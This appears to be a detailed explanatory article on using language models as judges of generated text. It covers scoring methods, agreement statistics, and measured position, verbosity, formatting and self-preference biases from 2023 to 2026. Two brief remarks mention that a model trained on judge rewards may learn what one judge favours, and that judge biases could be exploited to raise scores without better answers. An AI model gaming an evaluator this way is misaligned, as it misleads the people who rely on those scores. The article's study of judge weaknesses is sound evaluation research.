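# Language models as judges of generated text, and where their verdicts differ from people's

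## How a language model judges text, and how its agreement with people is measured

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It can also grade text when given a question, an answer that another model wrote and an instruction to rate that answer with a score. A model used this way is an LLM judge, or judge for short, and the model whose output it grades is the candidate model. Researchers have used LLM judges widely since 2023. How much to trust a judge's scores depends largely on how closely they match the scores people would have given. This agreement varies with the subject, the people and the way it is measured.

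### Why judges came into use

Researchers used to evaluate machine-generated text mainly by asking people or using a formula. People notice tone, relevance and mistakes, but asking them costs money and takes time, and they often disagree with one another. Formulas such as BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, used mainly for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a text a person wrote for the same task. This costs little and gives the same result every time, but it is of little use for a request like "write a toast for my sister's wedding", which has many good answers that share hardly any phrases.

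*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely automatic methods reproduced people's rankings of news summaries, using summaries already rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the best version of ROUGE averaged 0.205. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, reached 0.514 with only a prompt. That was still far from 1, and only a little above the 0.474 scored by UniEval, a much smaller model trained specially for the job. But rewriting a prompt for a new task takes minutes, which is less time than training a model like UniEval. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name and compared GPT-4's verdicts with thousands of human votes on chatbot answers.

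Judges are now used for more than benchmarks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing models, filtering machine-written training data, and providing rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Using a judge for rewards is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria from experts, in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. On 81 prompts held out for checking, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. A model trained this way may learn what this particular judge scores highly. A check with a second judge also showed improvement but was inconclusive.

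Companies also use judges to evaluate the output of live products, mostly as a supplement to people. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps) and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. People and judges working together may be more accurate than either alone. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared how often each correctly determined whether one business agent had completed its task. The judge alone was right in 75.6% of cases, human reviewers alone in 67.9%, and reviewers working with the judge in 82.1%. These figures are reported without confidence intervals, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

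### One judgement, step by step

A judgement starts with a prompt. Here is a short invented one:

> Compare two answers to a question from a library user.
>
> Criteria: the answer should be correct, deal with what the user asked, and be easy to follow. Ignore the length of the answers and the order in which they appear.
>
> Question: Can I renew a book that someone else has reserved?
>
> Answer A: No. Once another reader has reserved the book, you have to return it by the due date.
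>
> Answer B: Renewing is easy! Log in, open your list of loans and press "Renew".
>
> First explain in two or three sentences how the answers compare. Then write a last line that reads "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".

The judge's prompt contains a task, criteria, the material to judge and an answer format. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case in much the same way, but adds an optional reference answer to the inputs. The outputs it lists are a result, an explanation and sometimes advice for improvement. The judge writes its explanation first and gives its verdict on the last line. A few lines of code find the word "Verdict" and record what follows. If the judge doesn't follow the format, there is no verdict to record, and someone has to decide whether to ask again or drop the item.

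The explanation comes before the verdict because a language model generates each word from the words before it, so a verdict can draw on the explanation only if it comes afterwards. How much this helps depends on what the prompt asks for. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. With their default prompt, which already asked for a short explanation, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before looking at the answers, the number fell to 6. The wrong answers had misled GPT-4 on some problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the task and the criteria, had it write a list of evaluation steps, and included that list in every judging prompt. The match with human rankings rose from 0.500 to 0.514.

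A general language model judges text using knowledge and preferences acquired in training. The knowledge comes from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up facts, styles and conventions. The preferences come largely from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the answers they liked. Zheng and colleagues give this stage as the reason to expect model judges to match human preferences.

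An ordinary judge receives only what is in the prompt. You et al. call this the fixed-context setting and point out that the judge cannot run a piece of code to see whether it works, or look up whether a dosage agrees with current prescribing information. Newer systems let the judge search and run tools to gather evidence before it decides.

### Comparing, grading, and what to grade against

The library prompt sets up a pairwise comparison, in which the judge is given two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. This method is known to suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same output wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons, which already grows quickly with the number of candidate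 models. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and a hundred make 4,950.

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one output and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "correct", so a hundred models need only a hundred gradings per question. Zheng and colleagues note that small differences between good answers may not show up in the scores, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when someone replaces the judge model.

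A language model's verdict on an answer depends partly on whether it is asked to score answers or to compare them directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the scores given by Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, conflicted with its comparisons in 23% of pairs, for instance because the answer with the lower score won the direct comparison. The comparisons also conflicted with one another. In 15% of the small groups of answers they examined, the model's preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) or it judged A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

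Either method can include a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct and shown to the judge for comparison. The judge can then check whether an answer matches the reference instead of working out what is correct, which matters most when it could not have answered the question itself. However, someone has to write the reference, and the judge may underrate a good answer that takes a different approach.

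A rubric is a written list of criteria. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), every criterion has a weight, and the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the largest possible sum. Suppose the library's rubric gives 5 points for saying that the reader cannot renew, 3 for mentioning the due date and 2 for explaining how to reserve the book again, and takes off 4 for an invented fee. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but invents a fee scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3.

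The person who writes a rubric like this decides how much each quality counts, whereas an instruction to "rate the answer" leaves that to the judge. This gives the writer more control, but the difficulty is then in writing the rubric well. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists common faults in generated rubrics: they miss things that matter, mix several qualities in one criterion, reward what they should penalize, or contain near-duplicate criteria, so that one quality counts twice.

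### Reading a score from probabilities

When a judge is about to write its rating, the model has computed a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. Normally the software picks one and throws the rest away. Liu and colleagues proposed using them all:

score = sum over all ratings of (rating × probability of that rating)

Suppose the probabilities on the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30. The score is then 0.10 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.05. For another answer the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.05, which gives 3.60. A judge that reported only its most likely rating would give both answers a 4.

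Liu and colleagues wanted to reduce ties between their judges' scores. The judges wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and on some tasks they gave nearly everything a 3 out of 5. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues asked it 20 times and used the share of each rating to estimate its probability. Wang and colleagues add a correction for the probability that falls on tokens that are not ratings. They rescale the ratings' probabilities to add up to 1, because otherwise the score comes out too low.

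The method is now also common outside research on language-model judges. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a paper on models that pick up harmful behaviour in training, uses OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100 for how well they respect human values. If GPT-4o gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the score is their weighted average, 34.

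### Agreement rate, kappa and correlation

The simplest measure of how well a judge matches a person is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. Two raters who choose at random among "A", "B" and "tie" will agree on about a third of the items. If the researcher discards ties, they will agree on about half. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher handled ties.

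A lopsided set of verdicts causes a bigger distortion. Suppose a person and a judge each look at 100 answers, and each calls 90 of them good:

| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But if both had handed out their 90 "goods" at random, they would both have said "good" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "bad" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two have covered:

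kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It is well below the 90% agreement rate because the judge caught only five of the ten answers the person thought bad. A judge that called every answer good would also have agreed with this person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. With an even split of good and bad answers, 90% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.80. The gap also occurs in real data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites one with an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

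*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when the right labels are known, consistency with another rater is the wrong thing to measure, and that kappa can fall toward zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well. It proposes balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the percentages of each label's items that the judge identifies correctly. If we assume the person in the table is right, the judge found 94% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72%. This seems the better figure for choosing a judge to catch rare failures, provided there are correct labels to check against, which there may not be for matters of taste.

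Researchers use other measures for scores on a scale. A weighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. More often researchers report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's is based on how often both raters put a pair of items in the same order.

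None of the three correlations shows whether a judge is always too strict. If a person gives four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8 points and the judge gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, though the two never agree on a score. With a pass mark of 5, the judge fails two essays that the person passed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the deviation and the kappa for pass or fail alongside its correlations. The choice of correlation can also change which scoring method looks better. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4's probability-weighted scores had a higher Spearman correlation than its whole-number scores (0.514 against 0.502) but a lower Kendall correlation (0.418 against 0.446). They attribute the second result to the many ties among whole-number scores, which raise the Kendall figure without making the judge any better.

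### People as the yardstick

Whether a judge's kappa of 0.6 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. The standard yardstick is human–human agreement, the same statistic computed between human raters on the same items. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people who graded answers for accuracy reached an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and a judge counts as human-like if its own kappa lies within one standard deviation of that average. A kappa of 0.6 would look weak beside those graders, but suspiciously high on a question of style where two readers might reach only 0.3.

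This comparison can make a judge look better than it is. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a common design in which the judge is compared with the combined label of five experts, while the experts are compared with each other in pairs. A combined label is steadier than any one person's. Suppose three people and a judge each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, independently. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of questions, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three on about 74%, even though it is exactly as accurate as each of them. A small lead over human–human agreement may therefore come only from comparing the judge with a combined label.

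### Reliability and validity

All these statistics compare one set of ratings with another, but they don't show whether the ratings measure what they should. Social scientists therefore distinguish reliability from validity. Ratings are reliable if the same answer gets the same score on another day or from another rater, and valid if the score reflects the quality it is supposed to reflect. Random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

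A language model judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the verdicts of two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, hardly changed on repetition but clearly favored answers in one position in the prompt. Repeating the question would not have revealed this bias.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests validity in two parts. A verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it should change when a small edit does affect it. A judge whose verdicts rarely change will do well on the first part even if it misses real changes in quality. Seven judges in four domains scored 0.945 on the first part and 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect when a claim had been broadened (from "some patients" to "all patients", for example) but largely missed when one had been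 made more definite (from "may help" to "helps").

Agreement with human ratings is evidence that a judge is valid only if the ratings are themselves valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, doubt that they always are, and cite SummEval, the set of rated summaries on which Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Later studies that validated judges against these ratings asked the judges for a score from 1 to 3, or from 1 to 100, or for the better of two summaries, and one study did not define fluency. A correlation between answers to such different questions is hard to interpret. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, add that agreement with a reference measure is only one part of validity, which also depends on what people do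 with the scores.

Low agreement can have several causes, which the figure alone does not distinguish. The judge may lack knowledge that the raters have, or have it and fail to use it, as GPT-4 did with sums it could do on its own. It may have the same knowledge as the raters but weigh the qualities differently, choosing a thorough answer where people would choose a short one. Or the raters may disagree among themselves, in which case no judge can match them all. A reference answer can supply missing knowledge, and a rubric can specify how to weigh the qualities. Neither will settle a disagreement among the raters, so in that case someone has to decide whose opinion the judge is meant to predict.

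## GPT-4 against human voters in 2023, and 21 judges retested in 2026

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from a single result. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. They also measured several biases in GPT-4 and two other judges. Researchers have since repeated much of this work with newer models, and some of the early concerns now look less serious and others more complicated.

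### The votes behind "over 80%"

The human votes came from two sources. One was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. For example, one task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 (Anthropic's model at the time) and three small open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from two unnamed models side by side and chose the better one or a tie. They cast about 3,000 votes, under nearly the same instructions that GPT-4 received as a judge.

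The other source was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the answer they prefer. Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 votes at random from the roughly 30,000 the site collected in its first month. These votes are closer to ordinary use than the MT-Bench votes, but anyone could cast one without registering.

The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Zheng and colleagues then worked out how often a judge and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict. They did this once with "tie" as a third possible verdict and once using only the comparisons in which both sides picked a winner:

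| | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, first question: two people | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: two people | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and a voter | 54% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude-v1 and a voter | 53% | 84% |
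| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

The "over 80%" comes from the right-hand column.

### What changes when ties count

Dropping the ties removes more than a third of the data, leaving 859 of 1,343 votes on the first MT-Bench questions. The remaining comparisons are probably the easier ones, because many of GPT-4's ties were cases where it reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

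With ties counted, agreement falls from 85% to 66%. Part of the fall comes from the lower chance level, and the formula for kappa removes that part:

ties dropped: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

ties counted: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

These values only approximate kappa, because voters don't choose the three options equally often. But they suggest that chance explains only part of the drop, and that GPT-4 matched people less well on the comparisons the higher figure leaves out. The same calculation for two people gives 0.62 and 0.45, so GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as another person did by either measure, which supports that part of the claim. The "over 80%" figure applies only to comparisons where both GPT-4 and the person had a clear preference. Over all comparisons, they gave the same verdict about two thirds of the time.

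The lower figure may be slightly unfair to GPT-4 because the voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while every reversal by GPT-4 counted as a tie.

Dropping ties also makes weak judges look nearly as good as strong ones, because a judge that decides only the easy cases can have high agreement. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were ten or eleven points behind GPT-4 with ties included, but only three or four points behind without them. Both reached a clear verdict less often than GPT-4. Of about 3,060 comparisons per judge, 1,944 counted toward GPT-4's agreement figure without ties and only 1,475 toward Claude-v1's.

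Human–human agreement is also a lenient standard, because a judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with single voters more often than they agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared verdicts with the majority vote on each question. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the majority on 67% of first questions, and an individual person matched it on 81%. This test favors the human voters, because each person's vote helps form the majority and most comparisons had only a few votes. The fair answer is probably somewhere between the results of the two methods.

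The average also depends on which models are being compared. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes when two models were close in quality, and on nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant and sometimes repeated itself, so the test included many easy pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same product should expect agreement closer to 70%, against a chance level of 50%.

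When a rater on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed them GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by the fluency of its explanation. There was no comparison group that read an equally fluent argument for the wrong answer.

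The evidence is better for ranking whole models. The models' win rates from GPT-4's verdicts closely followed those from human votes. Errors on single comparisons tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a bias that consistently favours the same model does not.

### The biases as first measured

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers in both orders. They told the judges to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, chose whichever answer came first in 30%, and chose whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% and chose whichever answer came first in 75%.

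GPT-4's explanations did not reveal the problem. In one comparison, about business etiquette in Japan, it gave two explanations that each sound reasonable alone. When answer A came first, it called A more detailed and noted that only A mentioned dress codes. When B came first, it called B more detailed and pointed to the advice on avoiding eye contact.

This was a hard test, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. Position had the most influence when the answers gave the judge the least basis for choosing. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. In a breakdown by category, verdicts were consistent in 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons but only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities comparisons.

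The test for verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. Zheng and colleagues lengthened each answer by adding a reworded copy of its list, so that five points became ten without any new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or 2 of 23. All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical. The test showed that GPT-4 could recognize obvious repetition, but not how it would treat less obvious padding. Someone could also exploit biases like this to raise a model's score without improving its answers.

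The evidence on self-preference was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to distinguish self-preference from an ordinary difference in taste. A controlled experiment would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

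### What swapping the order can fix

The usual remedy is to count a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers swap places. In the test with two GPT-3.5 answers, this would turn 35 of every 100 GPT-4 verdicts into ties. A tie is often the right result for answers of nearly equal quality, but if one answer is slightly better, the rule discards that difference along with the bias. If a judge is strongly biased, the rule turns most of its verdicts into ties.

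Another option, which takes fewer model calls, is to judge each pair once, in random order. Over many comparisons, each model gets the better position about equally often, so the bias doesn't favour either one. It still pulls their win rates toward 50%, and no single verdict can be trusted.

Zheng and colleagues also put three worked examples of good judgements in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same, and the longer prompts cost four times as much. With GPT-3.5, the examples mostly shifted the bias from the first answer shown to the second.

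None of this helps with verbosity bias or self-preference, because swapping the order changes an answer's position but not its length, formatting or author.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, in what they describe as the largest evaluation of its kind. The models dated from April 2024 to March 2026. They made about 541,000 judgements on three sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons that people had already voted on. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled by which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Some models could reason at length before answering, but the researchers switched this off or kept it to a minimum to make the judges comparable. The results may therefore understate what some of these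 models can do.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51, which is 33 to 41 percentage points lower. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. With two possible verdicts, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, and with three equally likely verdicts, to 0.78. The agreement figure excludes every item that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, this is largely the same gap that ties produced in 2023. RewardBench has no ties, and its figures fit the usual correction for chance. GPT-5.4, for example, had 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

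The practical warning still applies. An "85% agreement" on MT-Bench goes with a kappa of roughly 0.5 once the ties are back in.

This table shows nine of the 21 judges. "Repeatability" is how closely a judge agreed with itself when it saw the same items again, where 1 is perfect. "Position bias" is how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5 when the judge saw each pair in both orders. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

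| Judge and release date | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 81% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.125 | 12% |
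| Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.192 | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 83% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.038 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.083 | 11% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (March 2026) | 83% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.020 | 18% |

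Model judges agree with people on MT-Bench almost as often as they did in 2023. GPT-4 matched people on 85% of non-tied votes then, and the best of the newer judges matched them on 85% in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) also scored nearly the same, with kappas of 0.451 and 0.457.

On JudgeBench, the same two models have kappas of 0.31 and 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. Newer models are much better at recognizing a correct answer, but that does not make them better at predicting which of two acceptable answers a graduate student preferred in 2023, because the students often disagreed with one another. In the 2023 data, a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual voters on only about 90% of non-tied votes. MT-Bench therefore leaves little room for improvement, and a new judge's score there is a weak measure of how good it is.

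A judge's result on MT-Bench also does little to predict how it will do on other benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Norman and colleagues give the largest shift as 14 places in their summary, but their full table shows 15. The exact number matters little, because only 0.03 of kappa separates fifth place from fifteenth on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on all three benchmarks, coming first, second and first.

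Companies still treat the biases of 2023 as current problems. Google published guidance in October 2026 that lists position bias, verbosity bias and overrating of related models, as Lagonsin reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Newer measurements suggest that, on ordinary chat questions, position hardly affects the strongest judges, and length on its own seems to matter less than it did. Position bias remains in weaker judges and in close comparisons. Formatting may be a bigger problem than either position or length. There is much more evidence on self-preference than in 2023, but the results have not always been in the direction people expected.

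### Where position bias remains

Norman and colleagues found that position bias on MT-Bench varied widely between models. With Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, one of the two positions won 69% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the split was almost exactly even. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002. The researchers had predicted that three models designed to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, the models' reasoning was suppressed, so this barely tested whether reasoning helps.

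A judge can have a low average position bias and still change many of its verdicts when the answers swap places. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020, but 18% of its verdicts changed. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average. MiniMax M2.7 was also the least repeatable judge in the study, so some of the changes were probably random. Anyone who relies on single verdicts needs to know both the average bias and the share of verdicts that change.

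The harder questions on JudgeBench raised that share for most judges, from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 4% to 2%. As in 2023, position mattered most when the judge had the least basis for choosing between the answers. The strongest models could usually tell which answer was correct, so position had little influence on their verdicts.

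Two decent summaries of the same text are often close in quality, and neither is simply correct. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each and did not let them declare a tie. When the order of the summaries was swapped, the judges picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for random choice. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B did best, at 24%. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the same model changed its verdict in only 5% of swaps on MT-Bench and 12% on JudgeBench. The ban on ties may explain part of the difference, because it forces a judge to choose even when it would otherwise call a tie.

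Claude Haiku 4.5 also had little position bias on MT-Bench, but it favored the second position when comparing summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the model's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. In 2023, most judges had leaned toward the first position. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same summaries.

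A judge's position bias therefore has to be measured on the kind of text the judge will evaluate. Low bias on chat answers does not carry over to summaries, and even the direction of the bias can vary.

### Repeatable verdicts that people do not share

Qwen 3 8B was one of two judges that gave steady verdicts but had a clear position bias. Its repeatability, 0.992, was the highest of all the judges tested for it, but its kappa on JudgeBench was among the lowest. Its verdicts were stable partly because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to 0. At that setting the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so if position influences a verdict, it will do so in the same way every time. Taking the majority of five verdicts from such a judge would therefore mostly repeat the same mistake.

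Scores for single answers can have the same problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every answer three times with a written rubric. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34.

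The nine people agreed with one another unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so disagreement among the raters is not the reason in this case. Both judges were too generous, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by about 10. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so many of them were probably poor, and the small judges may have failed to notice how poor. This doesn't tell us much about large judges in 2026, but it does show that a judge's scores can be highly repeatable and still too generous.

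### Length and formatting

All 21 judges in the 2026 retest had very low scores for verbosity bias. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and no judge exceeded 0.011. They warn that this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring. A near-zero correlation over ordinary answers also doesn't establish that length by itself has no effect, because longer answers are sometimes better and a judge that correctly preferred them would show a positive correlation.

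Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports a more controlled test, with less reassuring results, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. A Llama model and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where 0 is neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was about neutral. All the judges chose a complete answer over one that was cut off at least 88% of the time, so they did not simply reward length or brevity in every case.

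Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and got nearly contradictory results. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias but a clear position bias. Soumik found a clear preference for longer answers and a position bias of at most 0.04. The studies used different prompts, answer pairs and measures, so it would be a mistake to describe either bias as a fixed property of the model.

The largest bias Soumik found, which the 2023 study had not measured, was toward formatting. The judges mostly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same kind of content in plain prose, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76. This is an error only if the judges give formatting more weight than the people they stand in for, who may want bullet points in instructions but will not want them in a condolence letter.

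In Soumik's tests, the most effective combination of corrective measures raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate by 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, reached the highest agreement of any configuration, at 71% with a kappa of 0.55.

Another approach is to train the judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and its consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 16% to 65%. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) targeted the biases more directly. Its training data included examples in which only the order, length or formatting of the answers had changed, so that the model would learn to give the same verdict. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, increased its agreement with human annotators on one test set from 69.6% before training to 76.8% after it. Without the training stage that targeted the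 biases, it still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain in agreement came from other parts of the training, such as learning to follow a rubric.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell which, and two 2026 studies obtained one in different ways.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each of the twenty then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted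 how often it chose one particular answer both times when neither was its own:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing another model's answer

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs and the comparison answer in 43%, for a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% and the comparison answer in 42%, for a self-preference of −0.23. Eight of the twenty models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were near zero. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, scored near zero only because its position bias was so strong that it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders.

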